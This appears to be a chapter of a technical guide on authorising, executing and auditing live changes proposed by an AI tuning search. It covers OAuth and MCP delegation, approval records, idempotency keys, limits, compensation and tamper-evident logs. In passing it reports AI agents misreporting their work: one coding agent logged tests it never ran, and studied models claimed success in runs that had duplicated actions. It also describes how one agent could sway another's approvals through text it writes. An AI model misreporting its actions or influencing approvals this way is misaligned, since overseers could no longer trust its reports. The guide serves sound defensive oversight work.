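The head of operations can see the limits of an approved range, such as 10 to 40 workers. Approving "the best candidate" instead authorises anything the search could produce. That might be acceptable for three numbers with tight bounds, but a search that writes code has no such bounds.

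An approval also has to lapse when someone edits the approved candidate, even to correct an obvious mistake. If a one-line repair could keep the old approval, the execution service would have to determine which edits are harmless, and a program can't do that reliably for code. Comparing hashes avoids this problem because every edit changes the hash and so requires a new approval. Reapproval is sometimes tedious, but the engineer can review just the difference between the two versions, provided the evaluator tests the new version in full.

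### Passing authority along with OAuth and MCP

The shop can build on OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf. An authorisation server issues an access token, a credential that normally expires, and the program presents the token with each request.

RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, defines a way to exchange one token for another. When an engineer starts a tuning run, the search program sends the authorisation server one token representing her and another representing itself, and specifies which service it needs to use. The server can reply with a token that works only on the list of proposals. The new token's subject is the engineer, and its `act` field identifies the search program as the party acting for her. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the engineer. The shop should avoid that option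 because nobody could later tell her actions from the program's.

Token exchange does not ensure that authority shrinks as programs pass it on. Surapani and colleagues describe a well-formed delegation chain as one in which each step can narrow the authority but never widen it. RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, leaves that limit to the authorisation server's policy. When a request passes through several programs, the token can list the earlier ones, but the standard excludes that list from access decisions.

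An ordinary OAuth permission is a short string such as `queue:write`, which can't express "28 workers on the Irish queue". RFC 9396, from 2023, adds a structured field called `authorization_details`. Each entry has a type, which determines its other fields. One of the standard's examples is a payment, with an amount and a recipient. The shop could define a type for queue changes that holds the hash, target, parameters and expected state. The standard provides only the structure, so the shop must still define what the fields mean and have the execution service check them. An access token normally works repeatedly until it expires, so the separate approval record is needed to enforce single use.

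MCP, the protocol through which language models call tools, builds on OAuth. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's software kits. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. It says that servers supporting authorisation over HTTP should follow the specification, while servers that run on the same machine as the client and communicate through standard input and output should instead take credentials from their environment. This is convenient on an engineer's laptop but risky for a search. If the search starts a local tool server on a machine where someone has stored the production key, the server may pick up the key without anyone having decided to grant it access.

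For servers that do use OAuth, recent versions of the Model Context Protocol are mostly stricter about where a credential is valid. The June 2025 version required clients to state which server a token is for. According to the login company Auth0 (2025), this helps to stop a malicious server from obtaining tokens meant for another. The July 2026 version ties a client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them, so clients must not reuse them with a different one and must register again if the server changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must also check the issuer's identity whenever a response includes it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body.

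These rules make it harder to use a credential in the wrong place. They don't determine whether a particular call is wise or approved, because the authorisation server's decisions are outside MCP's scope. The shop can use MCP to carry a proposal to the execution service, but the service still has to find a matching approval.

### Permissions that are harmless only on their own

Least privilege is usually applied to one program at a time, so it can miss what several programs can do together. Suppose the shop adds an AI release assistant that reads test reports and can approve changes it considers minor. The search is allowed to write test reports. Each permission seems reasonable, but the search, which was never given authority to approve anything, can now influence approvals through what it writes. A sentence such as "this change only affects logging" might be enough to get a change approved.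 This defeats separation of duty in the same way collusion does, but neither program needs to intend it.

Surapani and colleagues suggest making one map of who passed authority to whom and another of where information came from and can go. The shop's problem appears only on the second map, where text travels from the search to the assistant. They identify the two main unsolved gaps in agent authorisation as limiting what permissions can do in combination and enforcing decisions while an agent runs.

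Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before anyone deploys the agents. The method draws the company as a tree of departments and teams and gives every pair of different resources a distance. The distance is 1/2 if they share only the company as a whole, 1/8 if they share a department and 1/32 if they share a team. A multiplier between 1 and 2 increases the distance for sensitive resources. The method draws a link from one agent to another if two conditions hold:

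- The second agent can read something the first can write, or the two can communicate directly.
- The largest distance between the resources involved reaches a threshold that the company has chosen. Where the agents meet through a shared file, the method compares everything the first can write with everything the second can read.

It then treats an agent's effective autonomy as including the actions of every agent it can reach along these links.

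Suppose the search writes reports in the operations department, and the assistant reads those reports and payment records in finance. The distance is 1/2, and a multiplier of 1.75 for the payment records raises it to 0.875. With a threshold of 0.5, the method draws the link and flags the search's influence over approvals. But if the assistant reads only operations files, the distance can't exceed 1/8 × 2, or 0.25. The method would then miss the link at the same threshold, although the assistant could still approve the search's changes. Parisel acknowledges that the distance measures how far permissions spread across the company rather than how severe an action is. The paper illustrates the method with an example and does not test whether it predicts real failures.

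It would be simpler for the shop to let the assistant recommend changes and leave approval to the duty engineer. The engineer will also read the search's reports, which may be persuasive, so it helps if the results come directly from the evaluator in a form the search can't edit.

### Authority that lapses when its evidence does

An approval can become wrong even if nobody changes the candidate, the policy or the settings. The head of operations might allow automatic changes between 10 and 40 workers because tests with the current payment provider showed that the whole range was safe. If the shop then moves to another provider, the test report is still genuine but no longer describes the system in use.

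*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) bases authorisation on this distinction. Evidence supports an agent's authority only if it is both valid and applicable to present conditions. A principal sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and the system works out how much authority, up to that ceiling, the evidence currently justifies. When a condition changes, the system re-examines the evidence that depended on it and may reduce the agent's authority, for example from acting alone to making recommendations. New evidence can restore authority, but never above the ceiling. Replacing the agent's model or letting it learn new skills can also trigger a review. The shop could run such a review when it switches its search to a new LLM.

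Each change in authority advances a counter, which Shajari calls the epoch. In the paper's example, a trading agent receives permission for an order under epoch 41, and the order goes into a queue. Before a worker submits it, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the counter moves to 42. A worker that treats a queued order as already approved would submit it anyway. In Shajari's design, the worker compares the two numbers, rejects the order and requires a new authorisation. The old warning about remembered checks therefore applies even when nobody has edited a permission.

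The shop could add the epoch to its approval record as a field. An expiry time alone would not be enough, since the payment provider could change five minutes into a two-hour approval. The epoch helps only if the execution service checks it when it makes the change, and only if someone has recorded that the approved range depends on the provider. If nobody thought of a dependency, a change to it won't advance the epoch. Shajari tested the design with prepared scenarios and a simulated broker. The software rejected outdated orders in those scenarios, but Shajari does not claim that the method would prevent harm in other fields.

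### Do narrow permissions cripple flexible agents?

People use AI agents partly because they find solutions nobody planned for, so a fixed list of permitted actions seems to remove that benefit. Oswal and Cadeddu concede much of this. A model chooses its tools and writes their arguments as it runs, so nobody can list in advance everything it will attempt.

Narrow permissions restrict an automated search much less than they would restrict a general assistant that must act on live systems at every step. The search needs freedom mainly in the test environment, where it can try a retry limit of zero, rewrite the queue's code or crash the test copy a hundred times without special permission for each attempt. If it tests 1,000 candidates and proposes one, the narrow permission affects one request.

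Some useful proposals will still fall outside the permitted actions. For example, the search might find that splitting the queue in two works better than any of the three settings the execution service accepts. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses an undefined action, records that an agent attempted it, and shows it to an operator, who can define it for future use. The record keeps one row for each type of action, because an agent in a retry loop could otherwise fill the database. It stores the names of the parameters but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. For permissions that already exist, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that a client start with only those it needs and request more when a task calls for them. In both cases, the agent can't extend its permissions alone.

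This takes time, and people who get many requests may start approving them without reading them. Checking every action also adds delay, and if the checking service fails, it blocks legitimate changes along with bad ones. This would harm the shop most if the payment provider slowed down during such a failure and the shop had to reduce the number of workers immediately. The shop could give a few engineers an emergency credential for that situation and keep the credential off every machine the search can reach.

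If the duty engineer always approves repeated requests for the same kind of change, the head of operations can authorise a range, say 20 to 30 workers, as long as the evidence for it still applies. This speeds up the search where the shop has experience, but a person must still approve any proposal to split the queue.

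## Limits, safe repetition and reversal of live actions

After the execution service checks an approval, it still has to make the change over a network that sometimes loses messages. Suppose it sends the approved settings to the live queue and gets no reply for 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived, the queue may have installed the settings but lost the connection before replying, or it may still be processing the request. The service can't distinguish these cases. If it doesn't retry, the shop may not get the change it approved, but if it does, the change may happen twice.

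### Actions that are safe to repeat

Repeating an action does no extra harm if the action is idempotent, meaning that f(f(x)) = f(x) for every state x, where f(x) is the state the action produces from x.

The shop wants to raise another queue, which resizes product photos, from 40 workers to 50. It could send "add 10 workers", which is f(x) = x + 10, where x is the current number of workers. Doing this twice gives x + 20, so the action isn't idempotent. If two replies go missing and the service sends the request three times, it adds 30 workers and the queue ends up with 70. "Set workers to 50" is f(x) = 50, which gives 50 however many times the service sends it. The execution service should therefore accept final values and refuse increments.

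Repeating a request that looks idempotent can still repeat its side effects. Shopify's *idempotent requests* warns that some of its update and delete operations have such side effects and need extra protection against repetition. If the shop's queue restarts every worker whenever it receives settings, a second "set workers to 50" request keeps the number at 50 but interrupts the jobs in progress again.

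### Idempotency keys

Some actions, such as sending an email or charging a card, have no final value to set. For these, the sender can attach an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same when it repeats the request. The shop could use the number of the approval record as the key, so that each single-use approval leads to at most one change. The execution service then works as follows:

1. It looks up the key. If the key is new, it stores the key with a copy of the request and marks it "in progress", in an operation that only one request can win.
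2. It carries out the action.
3. It stores the result next to the key.
4. If the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without acting.

If the service only marked an approval as used, it would reject legitimate retries as well as illegitimate ones. With a key, it can recognise a legitimate retry and respond to it.

If a request reuses a key with different parameters, such as 82 workers instead of the original 28, the service should return an error. Repeating the old answer would falsely suggest that the queue now has 82 workers, and carrying out the new request would bypass the approval. The payments company Stripe describes this check in its documentation, *Idempotent requests*, and Cash App also rejects a changed request under an old key.

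A crash is harder to handle. If the service stops between steps 1 and 2, the change hasn't been made, but if it stops between steps 2 and 3, the change is live. The key is marked "in progress" in both cases, so after restarting, the service can't determine from its own records whether the change was made. For queue settings, it can set them again. If the action and the key are in the same database, it can save both in one transaction, so that either both are saved or neither is. For a charge made by another company, it can pass that company the same key and let it detect the repeat. If none of these is possible, a person has to find out what happened.

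A key prevents a repeated action only while the receiving system stores it, and only where that system checks for it. Stripe's older interface may delete a key after 24 hours, and then treats any request with that key as new. *Idempotent requests*, from the billing company Chargebee, gives a window of 30 minutes, which is shorter than the shop's two-hour approvals. Cash App recognises keys only within one region, so a payment retried through another region goes through twice. Stripe's older interface also stores a server error and returns it on every retry with that key, while the newer one tries to finish the failed work.

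### How AI agents handle a lost reply

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested whether a capable model could manage without such machinery by checking the outcome of a request before retrying it. Nine recent models did office tasks, such as billing customers and announcing releases, on six simulated services while the test software lost, delayed or duplicated their requests. Li graded 25,930 runs against a record of what the services had done.

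When the service had made the change and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated the change in 0.5% of runs, because they checked for it before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and tried again, which produced a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, 74% of runs contained a duplicate, because no error prompted the models to check. The models reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

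Li also proves that checking can't solve the problem of delayed requests. If a request is lost, a program must eventually resend it to finish the job. Until a delayed request takes effect, it is indistinguishable from a lost one, so the program resends it too. Waiting helps only if there is a known limit on the delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds and a two-minute wait before checking, 99% of runs ended with every action done exactly once. With delays of up to two hours and a one-hour wait, only 84% did.

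When Li let every service accept keys, the models used them in 98% of runs without further prompting, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Models repeated 432 delayed requests under the original key, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining failures came from models that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1". The shop can avoid these failures by having the execution service choose the key.

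*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on the receiving system in tests of two small open models. The models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. In the tasks they could do, they recovered from a lost reply only 46.7% of the time, and simply retrying caused duplicate effects in 53% of all trials. Attaching keys raised recovery from 40% to 100% on a subscription renewal, where the service recognised them. But only three of the twelve test tasks had such a service, and the average gain of 10.7 percentage points across all twelve was too uncertain to establish a general benefit. Both experiments used simulated services and deliberately frequent faults, so their percentages don't estimate how often a real company would charge someone twice.

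### Preconditions

A precondition makes a change depend on the live state at the moment the change is written. The approval for 28 workers already has one, requiring settings version 57 to protect other people's changes.

The version check also handles delayed requests. Suppose the service gets no reply and tries again, and the second attempt installs the settings as version 58. When the original request arrives, it still requires version 57, so the queue rejects it. With this check, even "add 10 workers" can succeed only once.

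However, preconditions can make a successful change look like a failure. If the first attempt worked but the reply never arrived, the retry finds version 58 and gets an error. The service should look up the key before it tests the precondition. It also helps if the queue stores each version with the key of the request that created it, so the service can recognise its own change.

A precondition must also cover whatever else the decision relied on, such as the state of the payment provider. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues tested this kind of omission in *Atomix* (2026), which describes software for controlling when agents' actions become final. When they deliberately declared only some of the data a change depended on, 66 of 200 trials ended in conflicting changes.

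Strict preconditions also create extra work. In another of their tests, four agents worked on the same retail orders, some cancelling an order while others changed its address. Without protection, the agents caused three conflicts per run. Rechecking the data before each write prevented all of them by rejecting three writes per run. Someone then has to redo or abandon the rejected work, and for the shop, each rejection means another approval.

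### Limits on each action and on the total

Keys and preconditions stop a change from happening twice or at the wrong moment, but the change can still be bad. Deleting a volume (a virtual disk) is idempotent because repeating the request has no further effect, but the first request already destroys the data. The documentation for Nuxt, a web framework, labels a sample delete tool both destructive and idempotent. Setting the shop's retry limit to zero is also idempotent.

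The execution service therefore needs limits on what it will do, even with a valid approval. For automatic changes to the photo queue, they might be:

| Limit | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 5% more or fewer workers per change | One bad value does little damage |
| Rate | One change every 30 minutes | Staff can see the effect of a change before the next one |
| Targets | The photo queue in Ireland | A mistake can't spread to other queues |
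| Spending | €200 a day in extra server costs | The shop knows its largest daily bill |
| Duration | Settings lapse after 24 hours unless someone renews them | A forgotten experiment ends by itself |

Limits on single changes are not enough, because small changes compound. Twenty increases of 5% multiply capacity by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, which takes the queue from 40 workers to about 106. At one change every 30 minutes, this takes less than ten hours without breaking the size or rate limits. Twenty cuts of 5% would leave about 36% of the original capacity.

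A cumulative limit prevents a series of small changes from adding up to a large one. If the total may never move more than 20% from the level a person last approved, the service allows three successive increases of 5% and refuses the fourth. If the service instead measured the 20% from the previous day's level, the total could still grow by a factor of 3.6 in a week. Individually small orders can also add up to a ruinous total, as they did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

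The service has to check and update the total in a single operation. Suppose €190 of the daily €200 has been spent and two requests for €8 arrive together. If the service checks both against the €190 total before adding either, both pass and the shop spends €206. The service should reserve the money before acting and keep it reserved while the outcome is unknown. A retry with the same key shouldn't reserve it again.

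All this is fairly easy if one service makes every change. If separate services manage the photo queue, the job queue and the database, each can stay within its own budget while their combined changes exceed what the shop can tolerate. This is an example of the unsolved problem of combined effects that Surapani and colleagues identified. A shared budget would help, but every service would have to check it, so a failure in the budget system would block them all.

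### Dry runs and delayed deletion

A dry run carries out the checks and reports what would change without changing anything. For the shop's proposal, the service might report that it would raise the number of workers from 20 to 28, restart all 20 existing workers and add €15 a day in costs. Reporting the restart is useful because the three approved numbers don't show it.

A dry run's report describes the system at the time of the run, so the later approval should name the same settings version. A dry run also can't show how the real payment provider will respond unless the service contacts it, which may itself be a live action. Every system involved has to support the dry-run option, because if the queue ignores it, the dry run changes the live settings.

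In a task with many steps, each step may depend on the effects of the one before, so checking them separately isn't enough. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the whole task on a shadow copy of the state while holding outgoing messages in an outbox. The software checks the combined result before it saves the changes or sends the messages. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) similarly defines a transaction as taking effect only if the task's conditions hold and no rule about the data is broken. In both designs, someone has to write the checks, which can be as incomplete as the shop's first evaluator was.

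Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake that the checks missed. When the service is asked to delete a volume, it disconnects the volume from all programs but keeps the data for, say, 14 days. Any program that still needs the volume fails at once, and staff can reconnect the volume. The hosting company Railway changed how it deletes volumes after a mistaken deletion.

The delay protects the data only if the credential used to request a deletion can't also be used to shorten the delay or empty the bin. The delay also has to be longer than the gap between uses of the data. A monthly report might not reveal the loss until two weeks after a 14-day delay had ended. Storing deleted volumes costs money, and keeping customers' data may conflict with a duty to erase it, so the shop may need different delays for different data.

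### Rollback and compensating actions

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. For the job queue, this means reinstalling the version 57 settings, which is easy if the service has kept them. But this doesn't restore any refunds the queue discarded under the bad settings, because the old settings don't include the lost jobs.

A rollback is also a live action, so it needs a credential, an authorisation and a precondition. Without them, it may overwrite a repair somebody has made since. The shop can save time by including the rollback in the original approval. The duty engineer then permits both the new settings and a return to the old ones within a stated period.

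When a change has several steps and other people keep using the system, restoring the old state may be impossible. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes an alternative for long database operations, in which each step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ that semantically undoes it. The system guarantees that either all steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ run, or the operation stops after step j and the compensations run in reverse order, giving the sequence T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

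Suppose the duty engineer approves a proposal to give refunds their own queue:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| T₁: create the refund queue | C₁: delete it |
| T₂: start its workers | C₂: stop them |
| T₃: send new refunds to it | C₃: send new refunds to the old queue and move waiting ones back |
| T₄: remove refund handling from the old queue | None needed, as this is the last step |

If T₄ fails, the service runs C₃, C₂ and C₁. It can't restore a saved copy of the old queue instead of running C₃, because customers have requested more refunds since the copy was saved. Similarly, in Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, the system cancels a booking by subtracting one from the current number of reservations, since restoring the earlier number would erase other people's bookings.

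Subtracting one is not idempotent, however, so if the service retries a compensation after a lost reply, it can free two seats. Compensating steps therefore need idempotency keys, just as the original steps do. The service must also store the code for the compensating steps safely before it begins, because it will need that code to clean up after a crash.

Compensation is weaker than rollback. According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, it guarantees a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would exist if the original action had never happened. While the refund queue exists, other programs can read it and act on it. A compensation can also fail, and then a person has to finish the work.

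Some recent systems let a language model supply or run the reversal. *POLAR* (2026) describes two. SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of completed actions. *POLAR* objects that neither shows the recovery path before execution, so people can examine it only afterwards. The duty engineer would want to read C₁ to C₃ along with the proposal, particularly if a model wrote them.

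### Actions that nobody can take back

A compensating action cannot unsend an email. The shop can send an apology, but the customer has already read the first message and may have acted on it. Li's grading likewise counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later.

It is safest to hold irreversible actions until everything else has succeeded. Atomix, a system built by Mohammadi and colleagues, sorts effects by how they can be reversed. It carries out reversible effects, such as a refundable booking, immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the whole task is ready to become final.

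Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which the task failed or lost its justification, so no email should have gone out. Compensation alone sent 400 emails, and restarting from a saved checkpoint sent 200. Atomix and two older methods that the researchers had set up to hold emails sent none. All of these methods delivered every email in 500 further trials where sending was correct. The result is stronger evidence for holding messages in general than for choosing Atomix over the two older methods, whose main disadvantage was needing more code for each tool.

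Recovery from other faults showed a similar pattern. In a simulated retail service where each call had a 30% chance of failing, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or leftover effects. Restarting from checkpoints completed 16, and most other methods completed almost none.

Even with holding, if a task ends with two emails and the second fails after the first has gone, the system can only report that only the first was sent. Atomix also controls only calls that pass through it and relies on developers to classify each effect correctly. When the researchers mislabelled the email as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out.

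### Why MCP's tool hints are not enforcement

MCP lets a server label its tools in a similar way. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four yes-or-no hints, each with a cautious default that applies if the server gives no answer:

| Hint | Question it answers | Default | How a client might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if yes |
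| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add? | Yes | Show a warning if yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to call again with the same arguments? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes | Treat its output with suspicion if yes |

The post says these labels "aren't enforcement." A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files when a model calls it. Clients must therefore treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. Clients also vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. The post recommends sandboxing or network controls where a company needs a guarantee.

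Even an accurate hint may be too coarse, because it describes a tool as a whole. `set_retry_limit` is harmless with the value 3 but destroys refunds with the value 0. A developer could reasonably mark it idempotent, and a client that took the hint as a sign of safety would retry the harmful call without asking anyone. The hint also can't make an unsafe tool safe to repeat. Li argues that the protocol should have a standard argument for idempotency keys, a way to look up the outcome of every write, and stated limits on how long a request can stay in progress.

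The shop can still use hints to decide when its search assistant should show a warning. But the execution service should ignore any label sent with a request and rely on its own list of permitted actions, which records each action's limits and whether it can be reversed.

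## Audit trails: recording who proposed, approved and executed a change

Suppose the duty engineer approves the settings from the earlier example (28 workers, a retry limit of 3 and a cache lifetime of 20 seconds), and the execution service installs them at 14:07. Every check passes. That evening the shop's stock database slows down and orders begin to fail. The new settings have roughly doubled the load on the database, because there are 40% more workers and each fetches stock levels 50% more often. The evaluator missed this because its copy of the queue used a stand-in for the database.

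The staff on duty that evening need to know what changed, which program or person proposed it, what evidence supported it, who approved it, and whether the service did what that person approved. Surapani and colleagues ask similar questions about any action by an AI agent: whose authority it used, for what task, through which chain of delegation, on which system and within what limits. Staff should be able to answer all of these questions from the audit trail, without relying on anyone's memory. The trail helps them reverse a bad change quickly and find others with the same cause, though it can't prevent one.

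### A complete record

The record for this change might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 2,214 |
| Search run | Run 31, which an engineer in the orders team started at 09:10 on 7 October 2026 |
| Model version | Exact version of the LLM, and a hash of the instructions it received |
| Evaluator version | Hashes of the evaluator's code and of the recorded jobs it replayed |
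| Candidate | Hash 9f2c…; 28 workers, retry limit 3, cache lifetime 20 seconds |
| Score | 7.2 points in the search, 1.6 points on retesting |
| Approver | Duty engineer, through the engineer's own login, at 14:05 |
| Authorisation | Approval 412, under version 9 of the approval policy |
| Executing identity | Execution service, with its own credential |
| State before | Settings version 57: 20 workers, retry limit 3, cache lifetime 30 seconds |
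| State after | Settings version 58: 28 workers, retry limit 3, cache lifetime 20 seconds |
| Result | Success at 14:07; 20 workers restarted; no errors |

The audit trail should record the evaluator's version. If staff later discover that the evaluator's stand-in for the database hides extra load, they can look up every other change that relied on that version. They can repeat the test only if the shop has also kept the evaluator's code and the recorded jobs, because a file can't be recreated from its hash.

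The service should read the state after the change from the queue itself. If it copied the approved values into that field, the record would look correct even if the queue had ignored one of them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a design for recording agents' actions that makes the same distinction, with separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command that ran and its effects. The design also keeps the text the approver saw, which would show whether the duty engineer knew about the effect on the database. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because the reasoning varies between model versions and may contain private information.

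The audit trail should include refused requests too. The shop would learn something about its search from twenty attempts to set the retry limit to zero, even though none of them changed the queue.

### Why the execution service writes the record

The search process holds the most information about each candidate, but it should not have permission to write to the audit trail. Otherwise, a fault in the search could also corrupt the evidence of that fault. A self-modifying coding agent has already produced logs of tests it never ran.

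Software can also leave gaps in a record without writing anything false. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the records kept by agent harnesses, the software that carries out a language model's tool calls and usually writes the log as well. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent refused the reply, asked for one call, and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. With one of the models tested, it left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs, though each record looked complete. Dai and colleagues also had a language model review the code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and neither did a second model from another company.

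The execution service is better placed to write the audit record because every approved change passes through it. It can take the approver's identity from the approval record and the settings from the queue. The evaluator can sign its score report with a code that only the holder of its private key can produce. The search can then deliver the report with its proposal but can't change the score without invalidating the signature.

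As with idempotency keys, the service should write the first part of the record before it acts, so that a crash can't leave a live change without any record. If that write fails, the service should refuse the change, even though this will block ordinary changes until someone repairs the audit trail.

A log entry recording that someone agreed is weaker evidence than an approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email. An agent emails a document to a journalist, and its log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the firm's authorisation server has no record of permitting the email. The confirmation therefore shows only that the chat window logged a click under someone's account.

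### When a program uses a person's credential

The approver field is reliable only if nobody else can use the duty engineer's login. If someone stored that login on the search's machine to save time, the approval at 14:05 could have come from either the engineer or the search, and the record would be identical. Checking later logs would not help because they would all name the engineer too, as Oswal and Cadeddu warn.

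Neither the engineer nor the shop can prove whether the approval came from the program. The shop also can't disable the program's access without locking out the engineer. Zhao's example includes an email from an account that a person and an agent may both have used. Identifying the sender requires another record, such as one showing which program connected to the mail system.

### Making changes to the log detectable

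A person who can edit the audit trail could change the approver's name in record 2,214. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including the previous hash in each new one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is a hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Changing record 2,214 changes h(2,214) and therefore every hash after it. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the stored hashes no longer match.

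However, an intruder with full access could edit the record and recompute all the later hashes to make the chain valid again. One defence is to mix a secret key into each hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a small test in which this method detected all 500 alterations made to ten-entry logs. The method doesn't protect against an intruder who has the key, and the execution service needs the key to write new entries.

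The shop should therefore also send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its accountants. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, acknowledges that only such an outside copy can reveal that a privileged user has rewritten the whole log. If the shop sends a hash every hour, an intruder can still rewrite up to the last hour of records undetected.

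Bindschaedler and colleagues tested several levels of protection by altering a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten different positions. A hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on that entry. Storing a combined hash for each batch of 100 events revealed those changes too. To detect a complete second version of the log, they had to compare it with hashes published on a blockchain. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. For internal audits, they recommend a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite.

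### Finding one record among a million

To prove that one record belongs to a chain, the shop also has to supply every later record, or at least its hash. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The shop hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, remains.

With eight records, the proof that record 3 is in the tree needs three other hashes:

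1. The auditor hashes record 3 and combines it with the hash of record 4.
2. The auditor combines the result with the hash that covers records 1 and 2.
3. The auditor combines that result with the hash that covers records 5 to 8, and compares the outcome with the root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one record among a million (about 2²⁰) takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a version for logs that keep growing. Its proofs can contain up to twice as many hashes, because they also cover the path to a later record. In a log of 80 million events, a proof took about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The tree can also prove that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, without sending either one in full.

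The shop doesn't need a tree. At one change every half hour, it would write at most 17,520 records a year, and a computer can recheck a chain of that length in seconds. A tree becomes useful if the trail covers every candidate and tool call, or if an outside auditor needs to verify one record without receiving the rest.

### What a valid chain leaves open

If a hash chain is valid and its latest hash matches an outside copy, nobody has altered the records it covers since that copy was made. The records may still be false, and some actions may have no record. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to one harness and making the harness write false records. The chain was valid in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness omitted the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

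Stronger cryptography would not reveal a change that the execution service leaves out of its log, as Zhao proves. Suppose the service makes three approved changes one day and records them all. On another day it makes the same three, plus an unapproved fourth that it doesn't record. The two logs are identical, so any check that reads only the log must give the same result for both days.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal a false record either. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked people and language models to identify the altered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. The alterations were deliberately subtle, so cruder ones might be easier to spot.

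### Checking the log against someone else's

The company that hosts the shop's queue keeps its own history of settings changes, which the execution service can't edit. Comparing the two accounts, known as reconciliation, can reveal both missing and false entries. For one day, the comparison might give:

| Settings version | Host's history | Shop's audit trail | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
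| 58 | Execution service made a change at 14:07 | Record 2,214 | The two agree |
| 59 | Someone with the emergency credential made a change at 19:32 | No record | An engineer acted directly, or someone misused the credential |
| 60 | Execution service made a change at 19:50 | No record | The service failed to record its own action |
| 61 | No such version | Record 2,215 reports success | The service mistook a failure for a success, or wrote a false record |

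The shop has to compare its own records with the host's history in both directions, because starting from its own records would reveal only the problem with version 61, and starting from the host's history would reveal only the problems with versions 59 and 60. Matching entries is much easier if the service sends the approval number with each change and the host stores it. Otherwise, staff have to match them by time.

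Other providers' records can expose different faults. When the search set the retry limit to zero, the queue discarded 300 refunds without sending an alert. Comparing the refunds customers were owed with those the payment provider had made would have shown that all 300 were missing.

Reconciliation can disprove a claim more easily than it can prove one. Suppose the shop claims that the duty engineer approved every change to the queue in October. One change without an approval disproves this, provided the approval record is complete. To prove the claim, the shop must match every change to an approval and show that nobody could change the queue without the host recording it. If the shop has lost an hour of approval records, a change during that hour may or may not have had approval. Zhao recommends reporting such a case as undecidable rather than as a violation, and naming the missing record.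 Zhao's method is a logical framework, and nobody has yet measured how well auditors apply it.

Dai and colleagues tested reconciliation on AI agents. A separate program recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, the processes that ran, and the files that changed. Comparison with this outside record exposed all 28 false records that had valid hash chains. In a further test, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider had also stored all 708 calls to the model, and its copies matched the outside record exactly.

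In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 originals, mostly because the model never receives the last tool output of a run. After the researchers extended the list of exceptions, it flagged only one original. The shop will probably need similar tuning before its alerts are useful. All of these runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to production changes.

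### Secrets, storage and logs that nobody reads

An audit trail can become a security risk if it stores everything the service handles. A request to the queue contains the production credential, and an error message may include a customer's address. The service should record which identity it used but never the credential, and should leave out personal data wherever it can.

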